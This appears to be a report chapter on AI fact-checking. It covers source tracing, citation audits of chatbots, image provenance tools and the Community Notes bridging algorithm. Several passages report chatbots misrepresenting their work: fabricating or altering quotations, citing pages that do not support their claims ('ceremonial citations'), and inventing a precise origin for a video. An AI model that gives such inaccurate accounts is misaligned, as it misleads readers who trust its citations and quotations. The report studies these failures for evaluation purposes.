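Specialists who accept the same facts can still disagree about the verdict, as those who judged claims for *NewsBench* did. An AI checker can avoid part of that dispute through source tracing, which shows where a claim, quotation, number or image first appeared and how it reached the reader. For the crime claim, a verdict would be "false", while a trace might show that the candidate's post copied its figure from a campaign leaflet, which took it from a newspaper columnist who had misread the police table. The trace would link to all of these documents and leave the judgement to the reader.

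Tracing seems well suited to a divided public. If a supporter of the candidate thinks fact-checkers are biased, she can open the police table herself instead of taking their word. Tracing also explains where information comes from, which most Americans in AP-NORC's survey considered important. But the case for tracing rests on three assumptions that don't fully hold: that readers follow the links, that the choice of sources favours neither camp, and that knowing a claim's origin is enough to judge it.

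### A quotation and its three reposts

Suppose a popular post quotes the governor as saying, "We no longer prosecute violent crime." The checker searches for the exact words, then for fragments and paraphrases, because people change quotations as they copy them. It sorts the matches by date and compares them to see which post copied which. This traces the quotation to the transcript of a budget hearing.

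| Version | Words attributed to the governor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "We no longer prosecute violent crime in county courts, because the state courts now take those cases." | |
| First repost | "We no longer prosecute violent crime in county courts." | The reason is missing |
| Second repost | "We no longer prosecute violent crime." | The county courts are missing |
| Third repost, which went viral | "We no longer prosecute violent crime." | A screenshot hides the date and the link |

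The governor was describing a transfer of cases between courts. Readers can see this by comparing the versions, whatever they think of the checker. The trace doesn't establish that the state courts take the cases. Somebody would have to check court records for that. The transcript could also contain a mistake, so a recording of the hearing would be better evidence.

When the broadcaster Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, Canada's former prime minister, as calling the American measures a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do", according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and ChatGPT probably turned their paraphrase into a quotation.

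Finding the original can be difficult. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the chatbots searched the web, they typically ran two to four searches per question, adding dates, places and names as they went. Each search returned an average of 5 to 14 pages, depending on the chatbot, which could easily be too few to include the transcript of an obscure hearing. Even the earliest copy a search finds may not be the original, because people delete posts.

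### Whether a link supports its sentence

Links in a chatbot's answer are a simple way to trace its claims, but they work only if the linked pages contain what the answer claims. For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers about the news, which the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as links that didn't support the claim or no links at all. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of these links "ceremonial citations" because they created an impression of research without supporting the text.

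Of the 1,053 answers that quoted somebody directly, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. It also included two quotations, attributed to the union and the city council, that the journalists could not find anywhere.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other three chatbots. The test may have contributed to this, because each broadcaster told the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to its articles. All four products have also changed since mid-2025.

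Newer audits still find that the links look more reliable than they are. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write long reports. Their program pairs each sentence with its links, checks that each linked page opens, and has an LLM judge whether the page is about the same subject and whether it supports the specific facts in the sentence. If a report said that violent crime rose by 30% and linked to the police department's home page, the link would open and be on the right subject, but it would not support the figure.

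Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and over 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% of the cited facts for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest scorer, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. A long list of sources is therefore weak evidence that a model has traced its claims carefully.

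A true statement can have the wrong link, so these percentages don't measure how many statements were true. The scoring was also strict. If several sentences had no link of their own, the program assigned them the next link in the passage, and it counted a fact as unsupported whenever the judge was uncertain. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which 78% to 94% of citations were accurate, depending on the system, and a harder one in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

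Amani and colleagues analysed everyday chatbot conversations and follow-up tests. The link directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims were supported by pages that the chatbot had found but never cited. The researchers could find no supporting page for at least roughly 15–20% of claims, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy. Only 1–2% of the links were invented.

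Leaving out a claim's source page is a much more common fault than making one up, and the two faults need different repairs. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates statements that the evidence doesn't support from those that it supports but the answer fails to cite properly. A developer should remove or correct the unsupported statements, while the others only need the right link.

### Who follows the links

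Most people don't open the sources of AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. Many of those searches were probably about things nobody disputes, but people seem to check little even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, yet the students were mostly satisfied with the answers.

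The people who most need to check a chatbot's answers may be the least likely to do so. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their own habits, and those who already trusted chatbots checked less.

A trace can be useful even if few readers follow it, provided many people see the same answer. If each reader has a 1% chance of opening the source, a private answer with one reader will almost certainly go unchecked. With 500 readers, the chance that at least one opens it is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. With 20 readers, it is only 18%. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's public replies typically reach small audiences. A reader who finds a mistake also has to tell the others. This is an argument for attaching traces to posts that many people see, where a critic from either camp can report a bad link.

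Links also affect readers who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

The best evidence on how the parties respond comes from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read AI-written search results on nine subjects, most of them political. Some saw no references, and others saw links that were either valid or broken and invented. The invalid links increased trust as much as the valid ones.

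Links increased trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. Republicans trusted AI search results more than Democrats did, so links might narrow the gap. But if fake links increase trust as much as real ones, a narrower gap would not mean that the two parties had examined the same evidence. Links had no significant effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. They did increase trust in answers about inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police. Since police oversight is also contested, the results don't divide neatly into political and non-political questions. Li and Aral tested summaries of broad questions, so it remains unclear whether partisans would accept a trace showing that their own candidate had misquoted someone.

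### Whose pages the trail includes

Chatbots can draw on different sources to answer the same question. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither appeared in Claude's. In Stanford HAI's audit of questions based on BBC reports, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Stanford HAI attributes the gap largely to how far each company respects the BBC's limits on automated access.

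Tracing claims to their sources can produce a political slant that nobody intended. If the newspapers that one camp trusts blocked AI companies and the other camp's did not, claims would be traced mostly to the second camp's reporting. A developer could instead choose a balanced collection of sources by hand. Selected evidence greatly improved the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested, but the camps could argue about who selected it. A slanted collection need not lead to wrong verdicts, however, since the left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots that He and colleagues built were both right about most headlines.

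The program that DiResta built to write Community Notes about the midterms often couldn't open state and local government sites, even though official records seem like the obvious neutral source. Social platforms block such programs too. If an election official explains a suspicious-looking video on Facebook, the program can't read the explanation that any voter could, so it has to cite somebody else's report.

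This removes much of the advantage of tracing, because a voter who distrusts journalists gets a link to a journalist's article instead of the official's own words. It also causes delays, because on election day officials are too busy running the election to answer every rumour on their websites. In 2020, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published a Rumor Control page that quickly answered viral claims about the election, and DiResta considers it highly useful. A page like that, open to automated visitors, would give an AI checker an official statement to cite, although people who believe officials rigged the election would still reject it.

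Citing reference works can also make claims hard to trace. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a Le Monde article that only subscribers could read. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source in Stanford HAI's audit, outranking every Hindi news outlet for questions in Hindi. An encyclopedia article can be a good place to start, but it summarizes other sources. If an AI wrote the article, the claim's only source could be another model's guess. The sourcing could also be circular if the article cited a news story whose author had relied on a chatbot.

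Some pages that chatbots cite are themselves unreliable. To answer a question about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes, ChatGPT and Copilot both used a Czech site that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. In Full Fact's trial, a Gemini model falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Neither case shows that anyone wrote the pages to get them into chatbots' answers.

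Someone who wanted to plant a story could publish it on many sites, which would work best if few reliable outlets had covered the subject. A chatbot that searched for the subject would then find what looked like broad agreement. To guard against this, a checker should trace the articles to their common origin and count all the copies as one source.

### Where a picture came from

The usual way to trace pictures and videos is a reverse image search. A program reduces a picture to a short numerical description that changes little when somebody crops or resizes the picture. It then searches a large index for similar descriptions and sorts the matches by date. If a picture of a burning building was already online in 2022, it can't show an attack in 2026. For a video, the checker does the same with individual frames.

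A chatbot can also give a wrong answer that reads like the result of such a search. When Full Fact asked about the fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT replied that the video matched footage an Israeli outlet had first posted on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. The exact date and place made the answer sound like careful research. A trace should therefore include the earlier copy itself, so readers can compare the two.

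Two newer methods attach information about origin to the file. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record that can list the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it and any AI tools involved (gen-ai.news, *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real*, 2026). The cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the file or its record since it was signed.

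Google's SynthID instead hides a watermark in content as an AI tool generates it. People can't see the watermark, but a detector should still recognise it after cropping, compression or a screenshot, according to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026). Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. By then, more than 180 billion pieces of content carried the watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

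| Evidence | What it shows if the checker finds it | What it means if the checker doesn't | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | The picture existed by that date | The picture may be new, or the search may have missed a copy | People delete posts or edit the picture heavily |
| C2PA record | Who signed the file, and the origin and edits they recorded | Little, because many cameras and programs add no record | A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some software removes it |
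| SynthID watermark | A participating AI tool generated or altered at least part of the content | The content may still come from another AI tool | Heavy editing can destroy the signal |

The SynthID detector covers tools from only four companies, so it can't prove that a person made a file, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google also bars bulk queries, which makes the public detector a poor fit for an AI checker that handles thousands of posts a day.

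Neither method establishes that a picture's message is true, as Fernandez (2026) stresses in *Filigrane IA*. An accurate AI-made chart of the police figures could carry a watermark, and a photograph with a valid C2PA record could show a staged scene. Many of the videos that misled chatbots in Full Fact's trial were real recordings with false captions, such as one of football fans in Spain whom Grok took for protesters in Albania. A watermark detector can't help with those, but a C2PA record could if it included the date and place and had survived the reposts.

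### What an origin can settle

Tracing settles some claims better than others. If people disagree about what the governor said, the recording of the hearing almost settles the question. For the crime rate, the police table shows where the number came from, but not whether it includes all the crime. If the candidate says that the governor's policies caused the rise, finding the first person to say so does almost nothing to show whether it's true.

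A poor origin doesn't make a claim false either. A site that spreads disinformation can publish a correct crime figure, and a reader would be mistaken to dismiss the figure because of the site. The lack of an origin is even weaker evidence that a claim is false. When Perplexity found no coverage of Musk's gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's site, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made a Nazi salute. It should have reported only that its search found nothing there.

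Tracing also involves choices that can favour one side. In the governor's case, the checker has to decide how much of the transcript to show. A longer extract might include the governor's promise to bring more prosecutions, or an admission that the transfer had caused delays. The checker faces this choice even if it withholds a verdict, but it can link to the whole transcript so that critics can point to any sentence it left out.

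## Agreement across political camps as the test of a correction

Somebody has to judge whether the checker quoted enough of the governor's transcript, and neither camp is likely to accept the other's answer. Community Notes handles such disputes by requiring approval from both camps before a note is rated Helpful and appears under the post. Nobody at X has to rule on the claim, and raters don't have to trust the person or AI program that wrote the note. But the rule only measures whether both camps accept a correction, so a wrong note can appear if both approve it, and a correct one can be kept off the post if either camp rejects it.

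### How the formula scores a note

Suppose volunteers write two notes under the candidate's post about violent crime. Note A gives the police figures and explains that the rate rose by 30%. Note B links to the same figures but calls the candidate a liar who wants to frighten people. Raters mark each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.

The team that built the system at Twitter published its method under the project's original name. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict every rating with one sum:

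predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall average reflects how readily raters in general mark notes as helpful, and a rater's leniency is how far that person departs from the average. The rater factor represents a person's viewpoint, and the note factor represents the viewpoint a note appeals to. The formula multiplies these two factors, so the predicted rating goes up when their signs match and down when they differ. The note's helpfulness is the approval left over after the formula accounts for leniency and shared viewpoints. A note with a helpfulness of at least 0.40 is rated "Helpful", one at −0.08 or below is rated "Not Helpful", and anything in between stays undecided.

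The program infers the factors from who has agreed with whom on past notes, without being given raters' party affiliations, yet the factors reflect political divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, reran the method on X's public data. Notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor 95.0% of the time, and notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one 94.6% of the time. The factor also matched the main political divide in the other 12 countries they examined.

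Suppose the overall average and leniency add up to 0.3 for every rater of the two notes on crime, and each rater's position is either +0.8 or −0.8. Note A has a helpfulness of 0.42 and a factor of 0, while Note B has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a factor of 0.6.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from someone at +0.8 | 0.3 + 0.42 + 0 = 0.72 | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.98 |
| Rating from someone at −0.8 | 0.3 + 0.42 − 0 = 0.72 | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.48 = 0.02 |
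| Average if 90% of raters are at +0.8 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Average if the sides are equal | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness | 0.42 (displayed) | 0.20 (not displayed) |

Note B is more popular in the lopsided crowd, but only Note A appears. Twitter's earlier rule displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "Helpful". If we read these averages as shares of "Helpful" votes, that rule would have displayed Note B, the insult, and held back Note A, the plain correction. Changing the mix of raters changes B's average greatly but leaves its helpfulness at 0.20, so a camp can't get a note displayed just by having more raters.

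### Fitting the numbers

The program starts with only the ratings and estimates all the other numbers by minimizing the total squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Many combinations would fit about equally well, because most notes get few ratings (in the pilot, half had four or fewer). Wojcik and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows as each number moves away from zero. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of a note's helpfulness or a rater's leniency, but only 0.03 times the square of a factor. This penalizes explaining approval by helpfulness five times as heavily as explaining it by shared viewpoint.

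Agreement across viewpoints has a large effect on a note's helpfulness score. Suppose six people rate a note 0.5 higher than their leniency and the overall average would predict. If three of them are at +0.8 on the viewpoint scale and three are at −0.8, viewpoint can't explain their shared approval, and the note's helpfulness comes out at 0.49. If all six are at +0.8, the explanation with the lowest penalty gives the note a viewpoint factor of 0.47 and a helpfulness of only 0.12. Only the first note appears, although the ratings are identical in both cases.

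The penalty also pulls notes with few ratings towards zero, because it applies once per note while each rating adds another error for the program to minimize. When *n* politically balanced raters score a note *d* higher than expected, its helpfulness is *d* × *n*/(*n* + 0.15). That is 87% of *d* after one rating and 98% after six, so a note whose *d* is barely above 0.40 needs more ratings to cross that threshold. Notes with fewer than five ratings are left out of the calculation. The similarity of a new note's first raters is probably a bigger obstacle. Most pilot participants came across notes while reading Twitter normally, so they tended to rate notes on accounts they followed.

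After a first round of scoring, the program drops people whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, then recalculates the scores without them. In the pilot, this filter and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters. The filters exclude people who vote at random or out of spite, but they would also exclude someone who is repeatedly right when the crowd is wrong.

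X has since changed some of the details. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further requirement that a note's factor lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Note B would also fail that test.

### What changed when majority rule ended

Twitter replaced the 84% rule with bridging on 28 February 2022. Before the switch, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading tweets with or without notes. Notes selected by the old rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, and notes selected by bridging formulas made them 41% less likely. Republicans' opinion of the notes improved by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats' by about three.

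A second survey, in April 2022, found a smaller effect on agreement, 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. The notes that bridging selected informed both parties about equally, but nearly 80% of Democrats called them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

The new rule may also have changed the volunteers, though this is harder to establish. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the eight months before the switch and the seven months after it. At first, the rater factors formed two distinct clusters, one for each side. The clusters became less distinct from March 2022 onwards, including among people who had been active in both periods. Contributors rejected one another's notes more often, with the share of negative interactions rising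 from 0.32 to 0.39, but the rejections followed party lines less predictably.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors adapted to the new incentives, which a banner in the rating screen had explained. They also suggest that the extra rejections may come from newcomers looking for an easy way to earn the right to write notes. Newcomers earn that right by rating in line with the eventual outcome, and pointing to an obvious flaw takes less work than checking whether a source supports a note.

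This was a comparison over time rather than an experiment, and the programme was growing quickly, so other changes could have produced some of the pattern. The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weak. Ten evaluators scored 160 notes, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but chance could explain the difference. Bertani and colleagues still describe the switch as associated with more helpful notes, a stronger claim than their data support.

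### What a displayed note does

On Twitter, the designers randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others. Those who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later finding by Slaughter and colleagues (2025) that posts with notes spread less widely and deeply.

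Notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's main claim, but barely changed whether they called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted that the stated fact was wrong but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth. A supporter of the candidate could likewise accept that "doubled" is wrong and still believe that the governor has lost control of crime.

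People also seem to trust notes more than labels from experts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite this finding from Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), who compared notes with plain flags. Unlike a plain flag, a note explains what is wrong with a post, so the explanation may matter more than the fact that volunteers wrote it. ISD, a disinformation research organisation, likewise attributes the notes' apparently wide appeal partly to the context they give, along with their openness and community origin. It found that even people whose own posts had received notes often supported the programme.

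Notes usually appear too late to have much effect on how far a post spreads. Half of a post's reposts on X happen within about six hours, according to Bertani and colleagues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that between January and March 2025, the median displayed note became visible 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post. If the number of reposts still to come halves every six hours, about 17% remain at that point. A note that cut those by 25–34%, the reduction found in the experiment, would lower the post's total by only 4–6%. This is a rough estimate, and posts that attract notes may circulate for longer than most, but the experiment's figure is clearly not the reduction over a post's whole life.

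### The notes nobody sees

Most notes never get a decision. In October 2026, 88% had the status "Needs More Ratings", a share that had been fairly stable for three years, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an article written with the editors of Indicator. That name is misleading because it covers both notes that hardly anyone has rated and notes with plenty of conflicting ratings. More ratings could lead to a decision on the first kind but may not help with the second.

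The shortage of decisions also drives away volunteers. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Contributors whose notes never appear are the most likely to leave.

Notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to reach Helpful status. Around the 2024 American presidential election, 6.9% of notes about the election reached it, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in the same direction for elections in Britain (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%). The rate was 39% for notes about scams and impersonation, which have no political supporters. Prominent people on both sides benefit, because few of their posts end up with a Helpful note. Among posts that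 volunteers had written notes on, the share was about 3% for Elon Musk and less than 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign. Some of the hidden notes surely deserved to stay hidden, since people write worse notes when they are angry, and the rates don't distinguish bad notes from good ones that met opposition.

NewsGuard instead started from false claims about the midterm elections, and reported in October 2026 that 93.1% of the posts it had found spreading them had no note. Only 13 had one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), so the sample must have contained about 188 posts. Wack and Warren found notes on 7.0% of the posts of all kinds that Grok judged inaccurate, close to the 6.9% in NewsGuard's sample. The two samples are too different for a close comparison, but election falsehoods may go without notes largely because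 most falsehoods do.

A case from Los Angeles is better evidence that disagreement itself keeps accurate notes hidden. After the mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had added new votes for some candidates, including the incumbent Karen Bass, about a minute before it added Pratt's, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes in that update, more than Bass's 12,850. PolitiFact traced the false total in the screenshots to the count before the update. The county's figures were public, and a federal prosecutor appointed by Trump's Justice Department called the claim false.

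DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views between them. Of the 60 notes, 51 correctly disputed the claim. None was displayed. An independent dashboard that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones classified nearly all of them as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that a faction committed to a falsehood can in effect veto a basic fact-check. She acknowledges that too few people with sufficiently varied views may have seen the posts, but with an audience of that size, this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

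In October 2026, DiResta's own AI note writer submitted a note about a false rumour that the Texas Democrat James Talarico was in a mental institution. Such a rumour is harder to correct than a false claim about a vote count. A suspicious rater can check a vote count in the table Los Angeles County publishes, but a rater who suspects a campaign of hiding its candidate's illness has no similar record to check, and may dismiss both the campaign's denial and the journalists who report it.

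### Blocking is easier than promoting

The formula makes it hard for one camp to force a note through but much easier to block one. Suppose ten raters from each side have given Note A its average rating of 0.72. If three more people at −0.8 rate it "Not Helpful", their side's average falls to 0.55 and the note's helpfulness drops from 0.42 to about 0.34, which is enough to hide it. By contrast, even if all of Note B's supporters gave it the top rating, its helpfulness would stay near 0.21 as long as the other side rejected it.

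Truong and colleagues tested the published code on simulated raters and notes whose true characteristics they had set. When each of 2,000 raters rated each of 2,000 notes, the program missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40% under every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. Once about 12% of raters were dishonest and consistently marked down good notes, every note that appeared was unhelpful. By then the dishonest raters had shifted the consensus that the filter uses to identify them. Groups making up 5–20% of raters could also hide notes of their choosing.

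These results come from a simulation, and nobody has shown that 12% of X's raters behave this way. The scoring is also strict, because a note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 counts as an error if the program displays it. The finding about sparse ratings is more troubling because it does not depend on raters acting in bad faith.

People have tried to hide notes on purpose. Indicator identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets from then prime minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives, and posted their own notes saying no correction was needed. An unusually high proportion of the notes they targeted lost Helpful status. Some of the accounts' objections were correct, and Indicator could not establish who ran them.

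Such efforts come from more than one side and more than one country. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note, which lost its status after about a day. CJR also found at least 20 similar appeals. The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, quoted a user of a Harris campaign chat server who wanted volunteers to block notes "we don't like". The quote comes from an unfriendly source and is evidence of intent, but not of any effect on the notes.

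A few very active contributors can influence Community Notes without breaking any rules. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 1% of the people entitled to write notes had produced 31.2% of them. A displayed note therefore reflects agreement among frequent volunteers, who may not be representative of either political camp.

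Knowing a partner's party can also make collaboration less effective. Juncosa and colleagues had 432 people write a note on a political post alone, then rewrite it with a partner. Experts scored the notes from 0 to 10. Working together raised the score by 0.76 points when partners did not know each other's party, but by only 0.16 when they did. On Republican posts, mixed pairs improved their notes by 0.78 points and pairs of Republicans by 0.11, while on Democratic posts the make-up of the pair made no clear difference. Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the gain may come from a second try, but that can't explain why the gain was larger when partners didn't know each other's party.

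The experiment tested writing, whereas Community Notes uses political diversity only in rating. The experiment still gives some support to concealing who wrote a note. But raters can see whose post the note corrects, and if the post is a politician's, they can tell which party the correction would hurt.

### Meta's version

Meta's notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads began with X's published code and have since diverged from it. According to Meta (2025), the system counts "helpful" ratings from people who have rated enough notes and assesses whether those people have disagreed in the past. It combines the two measures into a "Helpful Consensus" score and publishes a note if the score passes a threshold. In Meta's example, Alex and Harshita have always agreed about notes on football videos, so a note they both approve also needs approval from Maria, who has always disagreed with them.

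In Meta's system, raters can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful", and a note can have just one link. A volunteer correcting the crime claim would have to choose between linking to the police table and linking to the page that explains how the police count crimes. Meta doesn't show who wrote a note. Unlike the fact-checks they replaced in the United States, notes don't reduce a post's reach. Nobody can appeal against a note, though Meta has considered letting people whose posts receive notes request more ratings.

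Secrecy is the more important difference. Anyone can download X's ratings and code and check why one note appeared and another didn't. Meta has not published its threshold and gives researchers no access to its data or algorithm, so Truong and colleagues had to use X's code for their tests. They cite a figure of about 6% for the share of notes that Meta publishes. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 94% were poor, drew too little attention or divided the raters. If supporters of one party accused Meta of suppressing notes, Meta could not point them to evidence they could check themselves.

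In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checking there. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, considers notes an inadequate replacement, The Straits Times reports. Meta had asked the Board how notes might work where ethnic or social divisions matter more than ideology. The evidence from X is fairly encouraging for Latin America, because Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were among the countries where the rater factor matched the main political divide. But a single factor can represent only one divide. Two people who vote alike but belong to hostile ethnic groups could be counted as sharing a viewpoint, and a note that insulted a third group might pass with support from left and right.

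### What agreement is evidence of

If a note is unfair to one camp, that camp's raters have a reason to reject it and the power to keep it hidden. Their approval is therefore good evidence that the note treats their side fairly, and better evidence than its writer's promise of neutrality. But this is evidence only about that note, and a system that displays only fair notes could still correct one party far more diligently than the other.

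Agreement across camps is also some evidence that a note is accurate. Suppose raters in each camp approve 70% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones. One camp is then 3.5 times as likely to approve an accurate note as an inaccurate one. If the camps make their mistakes independently, both approve 49% of accurate notes and 4% of inaccurate ones, a ratio of about 12. Independence is a reasonable assumption for partisan errors, and perhaps too cautious, because a falsehood that appeals to one side often annoys the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research that found high agreement between the notes X displays and the classifications of professional fact-checkers. Only 3.5% of proposed notes linked to a fact-checking organisation, so the volunteers weren't simply copying the professionals.

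Agreement between the camps does not guarantee that a note is true, because when they share an error, the second camp's approval adds no evidence. If both approve the same 20% of inaccurate notes, the ratio falls from 12 to about 2.5. Left and right might share a misconception about how the police count crimes, or trust the same mistaken news report, and the formula does not compare a note with its source. Wojcik and colleagues accept that notes need not meet any minimum standard of accuracy. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, told CJR that some Community Notes had been inaccurate.

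A note can also be accurate without winning approval from both camps. Under the same assumptions, 51% of accurate notes would fail to win it. On a subject where one camp approved only 10% of the accurate notes that went against it, 93% would fail. The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a post is true, and it is weakest on the subjects that divide people most. A reader who assumed that nobody could refute the Los Angeles posts because no notes appeared under them would have been wrong, since 51 accurate refutations had been written.

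The formula cannot separate these cases because it uses only the ratings. Suppose raters at +0.8 gave an accurate note on Pratt's votes an average of 0.98, and raters at −0.8 gave it 0.02. The note would get a helpfulness of 0.2 and a factor of 0.6, the same as the note that called the candidate a liar. Lowering the threshold enough to show the accurate note would also show the other one.

Giving each camp a veto treats them equally in principle but helps whichever camp uses it more. If one side accepted fair corrections of its own politicians and the other refused them all, readers would see only the first side's mistakes. There is no sign of anything so extreme in X's figures for the United States, where notes on Republicans' posts reach Helpful status more often than notes on Democrats' posts. But when one side badly wants to believe a particular claim, it can still block every correction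 of that claim.

An AI fact-checker could use cross-camp ratings without giving either camp this power. It could base its verdict on the police table and report separately how raters on each side judged the explanation. If one side rejected the explanation, readers would learn that the correction was disputed and could still open the table. But they would have to trust whoever gave the verdict, which is the problem Community Notes was meant to avoid.

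## Corrections written by AI and judged by people

AI note writers on X only propose notes. People rate these notes, which are labeled as AI-written on the rating form, under the same bridging formula as volunteers' notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, which three members of X's Community Notes team helped write, argues that people trust notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them.

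But raters can only judge notes that have been written, and the writer chooses which posts to examine and what evidence to use. A note can also do harm without being approved. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. The raters didn't approve it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a tweet that has since disappeared, CJR reports.

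### Entry tests, feeds and quotas

Miller and colleagues explain that anyone can build an AI note writer, but it must pass three automatic tests before raters see its work. The tests cover its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must get past a filter for harassment and abuse. For the third test, ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings, predicts whether raters will find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom 20% of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom 5%.

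These tests keep out spam and rants, but they don't check accuracy. A calmly worded note based on a misreading of the police table could pass all three. By the end of June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process, 32 of them had submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those 32 were still active.

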